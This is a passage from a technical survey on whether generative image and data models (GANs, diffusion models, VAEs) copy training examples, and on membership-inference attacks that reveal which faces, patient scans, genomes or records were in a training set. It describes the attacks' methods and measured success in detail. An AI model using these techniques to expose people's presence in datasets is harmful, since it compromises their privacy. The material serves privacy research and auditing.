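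BigGAN's typical run used roughly 340 million latent vectors, or about 260 per ImageNet image. The seven-point experiment needed about 7,000 per point. The same BigGAN run on 1,000 images would have used 340,000 per image. If the seven-point result applies to image datasets at all, which is a big assumption, copying should be rare on large datasets and common on very small ones.

### Nearest neighbours and latent recovery

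Developers usually look for copying by taking some generated images, finding the training image nearest to each, and comparing the pairs by eye. Brock and colleagues applied this check to BigGAN, and it passed.

Such a check can miss copies. People can inspect only a small number of pairs, so a generator that copies once in several thousand samples will usually pass. The result also depends on the distance measure. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) shows that mirroring a face is enough to make a search by pixel distance return a different person. The check can also flag images that are not copies. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) set a very strict limit on pixel distance for images resembling CIFAR-10, and nearly all the "copies" they found were plain blue skies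 or green landscapes.

Webster and colleagues reverse the search. They start from a real image y and look for the latent vector whose output comes closest to it:

z*(y) = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − y‖²

The search starts from a random z and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the pixel error, which takes about 50 steps. They do this for training images and for validation images that the generator had no part in learning from. If the generator has memorised its training images, it should reproduce them with smaller errors. The measure of overfitting is

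gap = (median validation error − median training error) / median validation error

If the median errors are 0.04 on training images and 0.05 on validation images, the gap is 20 per cent of the validation error. A statistical test also checks whether the two sets of errors could plausibly come from the same distribution.

They compared three pure GANs with models that learn by reconstruction. GLO has no discriminator and learns to turn each latent vector in a fixed list into a particular training image. The adversarial autoencoder compresses and reconstructs images, and trains on both the reconstruction error and a discriminator's feedback. The table gives the gap on photographs of celebrities' faces.

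| Model | 1,024 training images | 8,192 | 26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | – | – | 1.8% |
| GAN with a gradient penalty | – | – | 0.7% |
| Progressive GAN | – | – | 2.2% |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 26.8% | 16.1% | 1.9% |
| GLO | 75.9% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

The statistical test detected no overfitting in any of the pure GANs, but detected it in GLO and the adversarial autoencoder at the two smaller sizes. It also detected it in CycleGAN, a hybrid that translates images from one category to another and back, with a gap of 26 per cent on 4,096 images. Webster and colleagues conclude that reconstruction losses make overfitting possible even when combined with adversarial training.

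However, the table has no small-data results for pure GANs, because the researchers could not train good ones on so few images. At 26,000 images, where a comparison is possible, the hybrid and GLO also pass. The size of the training set could therefore explain much of the apparent difference. The researchers also measured the two hybrids differently, using the model's own reconstruction of each image instead of searching for a latent vector.

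The small gaps are still good evidence about typical images, since the GANs could produce faces they had never trained on almost as accurately as those in the training set. But a median would not show whether a few dozen images among 26,000 had been memorised. The method also misses some kinds of leak. One GAN that passed the test on faces produced recognisable pictures of the Eiffel Tower after training on photographs of towers.

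### Copying from small training sets

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *When do GANs replicate?*, managed to train BigGAN and StyleGAN2 with the original procedures on random subsets of three datasets (celebrity faces, flowers and bedrooms), ranging from 200 to 30,000 images. They drew 1,024 samples from each generator and counted how many lay within a fixed pixel distance of a training image. They chose the largest distance at which people still recognised the pairs as copies.

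With the smallest subsets, GANs produced almost exact copies. The share of copies fell as the subsets grew, at a rate that depended on the complexity of the images. The researchers measured complexity by intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent ways the images in a dataset vary. They fitted

share of copies = a^(b × complexity − c)

and found similar values of a and c for all six combinations of GAN and dataset, with only b differing much. They describe the share as decaying exponentially with both complexity and dataset size. But in their model complexity grows with the logarithm of the number of images, N, which turns the formula into a power law:

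share of copies = C × N^(−k)

Each doubling of the dataset therefore divides the share by the same factor. This decline is slower than exponential, and it leaves a small amount of copying even with large datasets.

The regularity lets a developer estimate the risk early by training on one small subset and extrapolating. In tests that held out each combination in turn, this method predicted the share of copies with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. It was less reliable at predicting how many images a developer needs to reach a given share. The median error was about 1,600 images, but the error for BigGAN on bedrooms was nearly 15 million, because a tiny change in a share near zero corresponds to a huge change in dataset size.

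Image quality is a poor guide to whether a GAN is copying its training images. Feng and colleagues asked nine people to rate each of 100 images from every generator. In three of the six combinations, ratings were high for the smallest training subsets, where the generator was copying real photographs, then fell for medium-sized subsets and rose again for large ones. The other three combinations followed only half of this pattern. If a GAN trained on a few hundred images produces excellent pictures, it may therefore be copying those images.

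A small training set can also simply make the generator worse. In experiments by Karras and colleagues, StyleGAN2 had a poor FID when trained on 1,000 faces. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) used data drawn from three artificial clusters in 1,024 dimensions. GANs trained on fewer points performed worse, and their samples lay farther from the training points.

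### Recognisable people without copied photographs

A generated face can show a person from the training set with a pose, lighting and expression that no training photograph has. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *This Person (Probably) Exists* with an "identity membership attack", which tries to determine whether a person was in the training set, rather than whether a particular photograph was.

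They trained StyleGAN on subsets of VGGFace2, which has many photographs of each person, and illustrate the leak with three of these subsets. One had 40,000 photographs of 111 people and another had 80,000 of 220 people. The third combined 6,000 photographs of just 20 people with 40,000 photographs of 2,000 people. For each subset, they set generated faces beside training photographs of the person a face-recognition network had identified. Some of the faces only resembled that person, while others shared distinctive features.

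Pairs like these are weak evidence by themselves, because the recognition network has to choose one of 8,631 names for every face and has no option for "nobody". The attack therefore relies on how often each name comes up:

1. The attacker trains the recognition network on photographs of 8,631 people, including everyone in the GAN's training set but none of the photographs in it.
2. The attacker generates 17,262 faces, an average of two for each name.
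3. The network assigns a name to every face.
4. The attacker flags each name that comes up about 20 times, ten times the average, or more.

The attacker needs only the generator's output and does not need to know how many of the people were in the training set. The counts in the table follow from the percentages that Webster and colleagues report for StyleGAN.

| People in the training set | Photographs | Correctly flagged | Other people flagged | Precision | Precision of guessing |
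|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | 17 | 52 | 24.6% | 0.35% |
| 58 | 20,000 | 30 | 44 | 40.5% | 0.67% |
| 111 | 40,000 | 41 | 18 | 69.5% | 1.3% |
| 220 | 80,000 | 37 | 12 | 75.5% | 2.6% |
| 440 | 160,000 | 12 | 16 | 42.9% | 5.1% |
| 880 | 320,000 | 3 | 18 | 14.3% | 10.2% |
| 20, plus 2,000 others | 46,000 | 6 of the 20 | 12 | 33.3% | 0.23% |

The attack found 41 of the 111 people and wrongly flagged 18. With the threshold lowered to two faces per name, it found 82 but also produced about 1,450 false matches.

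Many of the false matches are probably lookalikes. The network identifies about 86 per cent of real photographs correctly. If it is equally accurate on generated faces, it would misidentify around 2,400 of the 17,262. When the generator is trained on only 30 faces, those errors may be concentrated on the few people who resemble those faces, which would explain why precision is low for the smallest training set.

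The attack almost stopped working when the training set contained 880 people. This is partly because of the threshold, since a generator that produced only those 880 people would yield fewer than 20 faces of each on average. But the lower threshold did little better, with a precision of 12.5 per cent against 10.2 for guessing. A varied training set seems to protect people if none of them appears far more often than the rest. In the last row of the table, 20 people had 300 photographs each and the others had 20 photographs each, and the attack still found six of those 20 people. The researchers counted only the 20 over-represented people as correct, so the 12 other names it flagged may include some of the 2,000 other people in the training set.

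Results for LSGAN, an older design with about a tenth as many parameters, were more erratic. With 58 people in the training set, the attack found 49 and wrongly flagged 12, but with 111 it found three and wrongly flagged 32. On a different collection of faces, with 220 people in the training set, all 20 names it flagged were correct. Webster and colleagues suggest that the small network could not overfit once the faces became varied enough. After about 17,000 training iterations, StyleGAN's FID had stopped improving but the attack's precision kept rising, so stopping training then would have protected people without reducing image quality.

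Identity can leak in this way because hundreds of photographs of one person share the shape of the face but differ in almost everything else. The generator can learn that face as a common pattern and combine it with new poses and lighting. Whether this is overfitting depends on what counts as a new example. The generator generalises well to new photographs of the same 111 people but not to new people, because its faces come only from those 111. A search for near-duplicates does not reveal this, and latent recovery would not either if the validation images showed the same people. Hayes and colleagues' test on ten people had the same property, which was a flaw there because they were trying to identify photographs.

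The leak matters when being in the dataset is itself sensitive. Webster and colleagues describe a company that releases a generator trained on its customers' biometric data. A competitor can then find out which of its own customers also deal with that company. In MIT Technology Review's *AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces*, Webster suggests that people could also use the same technique to check whether someone trained a model on their photographs without consent.

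### Testing for copying by relabelling the real images

To decide whether a model has copied, one needs to know how close its samples would come to the training images if it had not. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, obtain this baseline by shuffling labels. They take a model's samples, a set of training images and an equal number of held-out images, and compute a statistic that is higher when the samples lie closer to the training images. They then pool the real images, relabel a random half as "training", compute the statistic again, and repeat this many times. The p-value is

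p = (1 + number of relabellings that score at least as high as the true labels) / (1 + number of relabellings)

The null hypothesis is that, given the samples, the labels "training" and "held-out" are interchangeable. This should hold if the held-out images are a random split from the same source and the model does not depend on the particular training images, even if it favours the kind of image it trained on. If it does hold, the chance of a p-value of 5 per cent or less is at most 5 per cent, for any statistic and any number of images.

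The data-copying test of Meehan and colleagues uses a different null hypothesis, that a generated sample is as likely as a fresh real example to be nearer the training set. Majhi and Bagchi show that a model can violate this without having seen the training set. They drew 200 training points from a ten-dimensional normal distribution and generated samples from a narrower one with the same centre. The average distance to the nearest training point was 1.77 for the generated samples and 2.14 for held-out points, because the generated samples lay nearer the centre, where points are densest. The older test indicated copying with overwhelming confidence. The relabelling test found no significant evidence of it (p = 0.91), because the samples were just as close to the held-out points as to the training points.

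The result also depends on the statistic used. The share of samples whose nearest real image is a training image detects any dependence on the training set, including ordinary overfitting. To isolate copying, Majhi and Bagchi count only near-duplicates, meaning samples within a quarter of the typical distance between a real image and its nearest real neighbour. Among 24 small generators that reproduced essentially nothing, the first statistic was significant for seven and the near-duplicate count for none. Both statistics detected all four generators that did copy.

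### Near-copies from GANs and diffusion models

Majhi and Bagchi ran these tests on seven small GANs and a series of small diffusion models trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. They drew 500 samples from each model. The table leaves out repeat runs, which gave similar results.

| Training images | Copies among 500 diffusion samples | Different images copied | Copies among 500 GAN samples |
|---|---|---|---|
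| 50 | – | – | 0 |
| 100 | 483 | 96 | 0 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 | 0 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the GAN trained on 50 images, 83.6 per cent of samples were nearer to a training image than to a held-out one (p = 0.011), but none was a near-copy. The generator had overfitted without reproducing any training images, at least by this definition of reproduction.

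Finding no copies is stronger evidence against copying when the training set is small. If one in 7,000 of a GAN's samples were a copy, a batch of 500 would almost certainly contain none. For the models trained on 50,000 images, the researchers also compared the samples with only 2,000 of the training images, so they would have missed most copies of the rest.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues searched much harder for copies, generating about a million images from each architecture with published models trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. To avoid counting images that were similar only because they shared a common feature, such as a blue sky, they counted a sample as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training image compared with that image's 50 nearest neighbours in the training set.

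| Model | Type | Training images extracted | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |

Every GAN had copied some training images, but the diffusion models had copied more, about twice as many as StyleGAN-ADA at the same FID. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues conclude that better models copy more. That holds for the best GAN, but among the others DiffBigGAN copied fewer images than E2GAN despite a far better FID. Membership inference was also less successful on the GANs. Using LiRA and the GANs' discriminators, the researchers obtained a TPR below 30 per cent on GANs at an FPR of 0.1 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent on diffusion models.

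GANs and diffusion models often copied the same images. A StyleGAN trained on half of CIFAR-10 reproduced 361 training images, and a set of 16 diffusion models reproduced 1,280. They had 244 in common, when chance would give about ten. Some images are evidently easier to reproduce, whatever the model. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that diffusion models tend to reproduce typical examples. The overlap is some reason to expect the same of GANs, although it does not show what the shared images have in common.

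These counts are of copies that a developer can find, because identifying a copy required searching the training set. An outsider with a million samples would not know which 150 were copies. This obstacle is weakening for diffusion models. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a way to pick out candidate copies from a single trained model without the training data.

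Copying training images would do real harm when the images are medical. In *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images*, Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023) trained StyleGAN and a diffusion model on brain scans and chest X-rays. For each of 1,000 generated images, they found the training image with the highest pixel-by-pixel correlation, where 1 is a perfect match up to brightness and contrast. The table gives the averages.

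| Training set | Diffusion model | StyleGAN |
|---|---|---|
| 23,478 brain slices from 313 patients | 0.985 | 0.930 |
| 91,271 brain slices from 1,195 patients | 0.957 | 0.919 |
| 1,300 chest X-rays | 0.879 | 0.838 |
| 5,216 chest X-rays | 0.853 | 0.844 |

The diffusion model's images were closer to its training images every time, although it had fewer parameters than StyleGAN. On the smaller set of brain scans, this could be partly because its images were better, since its FID was 16 and StyleGAN's was 45. On the larger set, StyleGAN had a slightly better FID, but the diffusion model still had the higher correlation. On the 5,216 X-rays, the difference was very small.

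Akbar and colleagues set no threshold for what counts as a copy, so their averages do not show how many scans were copied. Each patient contributed about 75 slices, and neighbouring slices of one brain look much alike, which raises the correlations for both models. This similarity also creates the same problem as with faces, because a generated slice could fall between two real slices of a patient's brain, matching neither exactly, and still show that patient's tumour.

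### Whether the training objective explains the difference

Majhi and Bagchi attribute the absence of copies in their GANs' output to a difference in how GANs and diffusion models learn. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images, and on a finite training set, the best possible solution generates the training images. They argue that an adversarial objective requires only that the generated distribution match the real one and doesn't force an exact match of pixels.

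The first half of this argument is sound, but the second half doesn't account for what the "real distribution" is in practice. With 100 training images and a discriminator powerful enough to memorise them, matching the distribution means producing those 100 images, so the ideal solution is the same for both objectives. The objectives differ in how directly training leads to that solution. A diffusion model receives a pixel-by-pixel error against a real image at every step, while a generator receives only gradients from a discriminator that keeps changing and may not respond to small differences in pixels.

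Feng and colleagues' experiments contradict the strong form of the claim, because BigGAN and StyleGAN2 copied small training sets with no change to their objectives. Those experiments also used pixel distance, so a strict definition of copying cannot fully explain the findings of no copying, although the two distance limits differed. In another counterexample, Majhi and Bagchi also found no copies from six small variational autoencoders, even though these models train by comparing their output with real images pixel by pixel.

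The small GANs may have been too weak to copy their training images. Their generators had 1.2 million parameters, compared with 3.9 million for the diffusion models. In at least one of the GANs trained on 200 images, the samples were farther from the real images than the real images were from one another, which suggests the samples were poor. Such a generator could not produce a near-duplicate by a pixel criterion, even if it had learnt a rough version of every training image. A shifted or blurred copy would also fail the criterion, though a person might recognise it at once.

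A fairer test would train large GANs and diffusion models of similar quality on the same few hundred images. The closest existing comparison is between StyleGAN-ADA and OpenAI-DDPM, which have the same training set and FID but differ by a factor of two in memorisation. That difference may be partly due to ADA, which is designed to keep the discriminator from memorising the training images.

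## Identifying training data from a GAN's generated samples

A generator that reproduces none of its training images can still reveal which images it trained on if its samples lie closer to them than to other real images. This was the case for Majhi and Bagchi's GAN with 50 training images. An attacker who has only generated samples, without the discriminator, can look for this closeness. The black-box version of LOGAN trains a new GAN on the samples, while later attacks measure the distance from a candidate image to the samples or train a single classifier.

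### Counting samples near a candidate

Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks Against Generative Models*, reasoned that an overfitted generator places more of its samples close to its training examples. Their Monte Carlo attack draws n samples and scores a candidate x by the share that fall within a distance ε of it:

score(x) = (number of samples within ε of x) / n

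The attack estimates the probability that the generator's next sample will be close to x. Ignoring distant samples was essential. When the researchers instead used a smooth density estimate, to which every sample contributes, the attack did no better than guessing.

The attacker has to choose a distance and a radius. The distance that worked best reduces each image to the 40 numbers (120 for CIFAR-10) that capture most of the variation between images, and compares those. The attacker sets the radius to the median distance from a candidate to its nearest generated sample, so exactly half the candidates have at least one sample within it. In the experiments, half the candidates were members, and the attacker labelled the top-scoring half as members. This meant choosing the candidates whose nearest samples were closest, so the number of samples within the radius made no difference.

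Hilprecht and colleagues tried to provoke overfitting by training GANs on only a tenth of each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothes. Even so, an attacker with a million generated samples was right about only 51.6 per cent of the Fashion-MNIST images and 51.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images.

### Testing a whole set of records

A regulator may want to know whether a company trained a model on a particular hospital's records without permission. The regulator only needs to test the records as a group. Hilprecht and colleagues give the regulator two sets of 100 images, one from the training data and one the model was not trained on. The regulator scores all 200 images, takes the 100 with the highest scores, and picks the set that supplied more of them as the one from the training data.

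| Training data of the GAN | Single images | Sets of 100 | Sets of 100, using the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | – | 75% | about 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.6% | 70% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.3% | 65% | 100% |

The gain from testing sets is consistent with adding up many weak signals. On CIFAR-10, about 51.3 of the 100 members should be in the top half. If the images behave independently, this number varies between trials with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the training set should be identified correctly about 64 per cent of the time, close to the 65 per cent measured. The same calculation gives about 87 per cent for sets of 1,000 images. An attacker can therefore detect the use of a large dataset even when the leak is too weak to expose any one person.

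If the test is used as evidence against a company, the comparison set needs to come from the same source as the suspected records. Otherwise the result may only reflect the generator's tendency to produce one kind of record. The test also always selects one of the two sets, even if the company used neither. Hilprecht and colleagues suggest repeating it with different subsets to see whether it selects the suspected records more often than chance would explain.

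Whether the discriminator or the generator revealed more about the training data depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the generator's images were too blurry to show recognisable objects, but an attacker could use the discriminator to identify individual members of the training set with 97.6 per cent accuracy. On MNIST, the discriminator's scores were of almost no use to the attacker, who could identify the training set from the generated samples three times out of four.

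The same attack worked better on variational autoencoders trained on the same amount of data. For sets of 100 images, its accuracy was 99.75 per cent on MNIST and 90 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was 72.5 per cent, within the margin of error of the GAN result.

### Reconstruction error and the attacker's access

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *GAN-Leaks*, score a candidate by how closely the generator can reproduce it. For images, they add together the squared difference in pixels and a difference in the features that a pretrained network extracts, which is closer to human judgement. How the attacker finds the best reproduction depends on the access available:

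- An attacker who has only a batch of samples takes the one nearest to the candidate.
- An attacker who can choose the latent vectors tries different ones and keeps those that bring the output closer to the candidate.
- An attacker who has the generator's parameters can compute how each change to the latent vector affects the error, which makes the search faster and more accurate. This is the latent recovery that Webster and colleagues used to measure overfitting.

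The table gives the AUC for generators trained on 20,000 randomly chosen photographs from CelebA. WGAN-GP is a GAN with a gradient penalty, and VAEGAN is a hybrid that also trains on a reconstruction loss.

| Attacker's access | Progressive GAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Choice of latent vectors | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Generator's parameters | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

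Chen and colleagues contrast this with classifiers, for which earlier research found that the best black-box attacks were almost as good as white-box ones. A likely reason is that anyone can submit a candidate to a classifier and read its score. A generator accepts only latent vectors, so an attacker who has only samples has to rely on one of them being close to the candidate.

For the three pure GANs, though, the gain from having the parameters was only 0.01 to 0.03. An attacker who could choose the latent vectors, as users of some image-editing tools can, could get most of that gain without them. The gain rose to between 0.04 and 0.06 when the training set contained every photograph of certain people and none of anyone else. Members and non-members then showed different people, so the attack could also benefit from identity leakage.

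### Correcting for difficult candidates

Some photographs are hard for any generator to reproduce, whether or not it trained on them. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a reference generator, which the attacker trains on similar data that excludes the candidate:

calibrated error = error with the target − error with the reference

The figures below are invented.

| | Plain portrait | Portrait with hat and sunglasses |
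|---|---|---|
| Error with the target generator | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Error with the reference generator | 0.021 | 0.090 |
| Calibrated error | −0.001 | −0.030 |

Without calibration, the plain portrait looks like the member because the target reproduces it with a third of the second portrait's error. But the reference generator, which wasn't trained on the plain portrait, reproduces it almost as well. With calibration, the second portrait looks more like the member because the target reproduces it much better than the reference does. LiRA corrects for difficulty in the same way, but it uses many shadow models, so it can also estimate how much the scores vary by chance.

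Chen and colleagues justify the subtraction with Bayes' rule. They assume that the probability of ending up with a particular generator is proportional to exp(−total error on its training records). If half the candidates are members, the log-odds that x is a member are then

−error(x, target) − log E[exp(−error(x, θ))]

where the average is over generators θ trained without x. Replacing this average with a single reference generator gives error(x, reference) − error(x, target), which is the calibrated error with its sign reversed. GAN training does not minimise reconstruction error, so the assumption is doubtful, and the argument is better read as a motivation for the method than as a proof that it is optimal.

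The next table shows the AUC before and after calibration. These generators trained on 20,000 photographs selected by person, so the figures include some identity leakage.

| Attacker's access | Progressive GAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.51 → 0.52 |
| Choice of latent vectors | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Generator's parameters | 0.59 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.64 | 0.55 → 0.55 |

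Calibration helped most when the attacker had the target generator's parameters, but that attacker also had a reference generator with the same architecture as the target. The other attackers used a Progressive GAN trained on a different collection of faces as their reference. Some of the larger gain may come from the closer match between reference and target.

For comparison, LOGAN's discriminator attack reached an AUC of 0.91 on the Progressive GAN and 0.83 on each of the other two. The generator-only attack therefore missed most of what these GANs had retained about their training photographs.

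### How the leak shrinks with more training data

The results above are for 20,000 training photographs. Chen and colleagues also trained GANs on much smaller sets, including intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database and Instagram users' check-in locations around New York. The table gives the AUC for an attacker who has only samples and does not calibrate. MedGAN is designed for patient records.

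| Training records | Progressive GAN, faces | WGAN-GP, faces | WGAN-GP, patients | MedGAN, patients | WGAN-GP, locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 8,192 | – | – | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – | – | – |

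The attacker could separate members from non-members almost perfectly when the GAN was trained on up to 512 faces, but did hardly better than guessing when it was trained on 20,000. The training-set size at which the leak disappears depends on the model as well as the data, since MedGAN revealed little about 512 patients while WGAN-GP revealed a good deal.

The measured leakage also depends on the attack. Calibration raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.67 for WGAN-GP trained on 4,096 patients, and from 0.50 to 0.65 for the generator trained on 4,096 location records. A developer who had tried only the simple attack, without calibration, would have concluded that both generators were nearly safe. Collecting more samples helped much less. Increasing the number from 20,000 to 100,000 raised the calibrated AUC from 0.54 to 0.55 against the Progressive GAN trained on 20,000 faces.

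Chen and colleagues do not report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. An AUC of 0.51 rules out a leak that affects most people in the training set, but a small number could still be easy to identify.

### Training a detector

Distance-based attacks need someone to choose a suitable distance. Olagoke and colleagues instead use a neural network that learns how to distinguish generated samples from real ones. The attacker trains this network, the detector, on samples from the generator and fresh real records from the same source as the training data. A candidate's membership score is the detector's estimated probability that it came from the generator. Since every candidate is a real record, the attack relies on the detector being more likely to mistake training records for generated ones than other real records.

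Olagoke and colleagues prove that this is the best possible attack under a simple model of the generator. Let P(x) be the probability of a record in the population, T(x) its probability when drawing at random from the training set, and G(x) its probability under the generator. Suppose that the generator behaves like the population a share β of the time and otherwise returns a training record:

G(x) = β P(x) + (1 − β) T(x)

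Dividing by P(x) gives

G(x)/P(x) = β + (1 − β) × T(x)/P(x)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test of whether a record came from the training set or the population compares T(x)/P(x) with a threshold. The attacker cannot compute this ratio. But the equation shows that G(x)/P(x) rises with T(x)/P(x) if β is below 1, so both ratios rank the candidates in the same order. An ideal detector's output, derived in the same way as the ideal discriminator's, is G(x)/(G(x) + P(x)), which also rises with G(x)/P(x). A threshold on this output therefore gives the highest TPR any attack can have at the same FPR.

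Suppose a record makes up one in 1,000 of the population and is one of 100 training records, so that T/P is 10. If the generator copies a training record 10 per cent of the time, G/P is 0.9 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9, and the ideal detector outputs 0.66. For a record outside the training set, G/P is 0.9 and the output is 0.47. If the generator copies only 1 per cent of the time, the two outputs are 0.52 and 0.50. The training record still scores higher, but a real detector trained on limited samples could easily miss so small a difference. The theorem guarantees only that no attack does better than the ideal detector, which may itself do poorly.

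### Where the mixture assumption fails

The mixture model assumes that every sample is either an exact copy of a training record or indistinguishable from a new real one. Olagoke and colleagues searched more than a million samples from their generators of genetic data and found no exact copies. If the model were right, β would be almost exactly 1 and there would be nothing for the detector to find.

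Their detectors nevertheless distinguished generated genomes from real ones with 93 to 99.9 per cent accuracy. Under the mixture model, a detector can't recognise the share β of samples that match the population, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β/2. An accuracy of 93 per cent would mean that at least 86 per cent of the samples were copies. The detectors must instead have learned to recognise flaws in the generated genomes that real training records don't have.

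An actual detector therefore responds both to how artificial a record looks and to whether the generator produces unusually many samples near it. Only the second has much to do with membership. Olagoke and colleagues call the assumption strong. They use the theorem to explain why the detector beats guessing, and think the detector is probably far from the best possible attack.

### Results on genomes and photographs

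Membership in a genetic database can be sensitive, and an early attack on such data led the US National Institutes of Health to temporarily restrict access to summary statistics. Olagoke and colleagues trained GANs on records of single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions where people's DNA commonly differs. They used 3,000 records from the 1000 Genomes collection and 6,500 from dbGaP, a US government database.

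The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent, averaged over 11 training runs. The distance attack takes the distance to the nearest generated record and subtracts the distance to the nearest fresh real one, similar to Chen and colleagues' calibration. The extended detector takes such distances and an estimate of the ratio G/P as additional inputs.

| GAN and training data | SNPs | Distance attack | Detector | Extended detector |
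|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, 1000 Genomes | 805 | 7.8% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Original GAN, 1000 Genomes | 5,000 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Original GAN, 1000 Genomes | 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| WGAN-GP, dbGaP | 805 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| WGAN-GP, dbGaP | 5,000 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| WGAN-GP, dbGaP | 10,000 | 2.1% | 3.3% | 6.1% |

The plain detector did slightly better than guessing in every case, and adding distances improved it in five of the six. Using more SNPs reduced the leak on 1000 Genomes but increased it on dbGaP. The reason is unclear because the GAN, the database and the number of training records all differ between the two halves of the table.

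The best detector result was a TPR of 6.4 per cent at an FPR of 1 per cent. At those rates, about 86 per cent of the records labelled as members would be members if half the candidates were, but only 6 per cent would be if one candidate in a hundred were. At an FPR of 0.1 per cent, the extended detector's TPR reached 1.6 per cent, sixteen times the rate expected from guessing. That figure, for WGAN-GP with 10,000 SNPs, is less dependable because each test on dbGaP used only 1,000 records, including members, so an FPR of 0.1 per cent amounts to less than one false positive.

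The leak was even smaller on photographs. Olagoke and colleagues trained four GANs on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and tried three detector designs. At an FPR of 1 per cent, the best design for each GAN had a TPR of 2.2 per cent on BigGAN, 2.0 per cent on a GAN with a projection discriminator and 1.4 per cent on DCGAN. No design was the best on all three.

The highest reported true positive rate (TPR) on images, six times the rate of guessing, comes from a distance attack at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. This attack had exactly the same TPR on BigGAN, DCGAN and ContraGAN at each of four false positive rates. Three different generators are unlikely to leak equally, so the scores probably depended on the real reference images and not on the generators. The sixfold result is also based on few images, since with about 1,000 non-members it means six members found for one false alarm.

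Olagoke and colleagues conclude that GANs seem to leak less through their samples than variational autoencoders and diffusion models do, but they leave open whether GANs are more private or the attacks on them are weaker. Hilprecht and colleagues used the same attack on GANs and variational autoencoders, and their results support the explanation that GANs are more private than autoencoders. The conclusion does not extend to a GAN as a whole, because attacks that use the discriminator often identify far more of the training data.

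### Benchmarks on tabular data

Companies and hospitals increasingly release synthetic tabular data in place of real data, often without saying what generated it. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested nine generators on 48 public datasets. They assumed an attacker who has the synthetic data and some fresh real records but knows nothing about the generator. For each generator and dataset, they ran a range of attacks and kept the best result. The table gives averages over all datasets.

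| Generator | Type | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATE-GAN | GAN | 0.536 | 2.8% | 14.8% |
| CT-GAN | GAN | 0.544 | 2.8% | 15.4% |
| ADS-GAN | GAN | 0.546 | 3.0% | 15.4% |
| N-Flow | normalising flow | 0.538 | 2.7% | 14.6% |
| TabDDPM | diffusion | 0.548 | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| TVAE | variational autoencoder | 0.551 | 3.0% | 16.6% |
| ARF | random forests | 0.564 | 3.4% | 17.5% |
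| TabSyn | diffusion | 0.569 | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| REaLTabFormer | language model | 0.594 | 5.4% | 22.4% |

The three GANs are among the four generators with the lowest AUC, perhaps because they imitate the real table poorly and so reveal less about it, rather than because of their design. Across the nine generators, those that produced better synthetic data also leaked more, and TabSyn and REaLTabFormer ranked highest for both quality and leakage.

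Ward and colleagues take the TPRs at very low FPRs to mean that 2 to 5 per cent of training records are perfectly detectable. Some of this is probably chance, because their design leaves only 100 non-members in a dataset of 1,000 records. An attack with no information would rank about 1 per cent of members above all 100 by chance, and the best of ten unrelated attacks of this kind would rank about 3 per cent. On datasets of 10,000 records or more, chance would account for only about 0.3 per cent.

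PATE-GAN's results are another reason for caution. It was trained with differential privacy at ε = 1, which should limit the TPR to about 0.3 per cent, plus a tiny allowance, at an FPR of 0.1 per cent. The measured TPR was 2.8 per cent, about ten times that limit. Either the software does not provide the privacy it guarantees, or choosing the best attack afterwards inflated the result. On ten datasets, the attacks found 19 per cent of PATE-GAN's training records without a false alarm. Ward and colleagues take this as a failure of the protection, but they selected those datasets because the attacks did best on them.

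No attack was best in every case. One of the two most successful divides the number of synthetic records among a candidate's nearest neighbours by the number of real reference records among them. This is effectively a calibrated version of Hilprecht and colleagues' count, and it ranked higher on average among the ten attacks (3.6, compared with 6.0 for the original).

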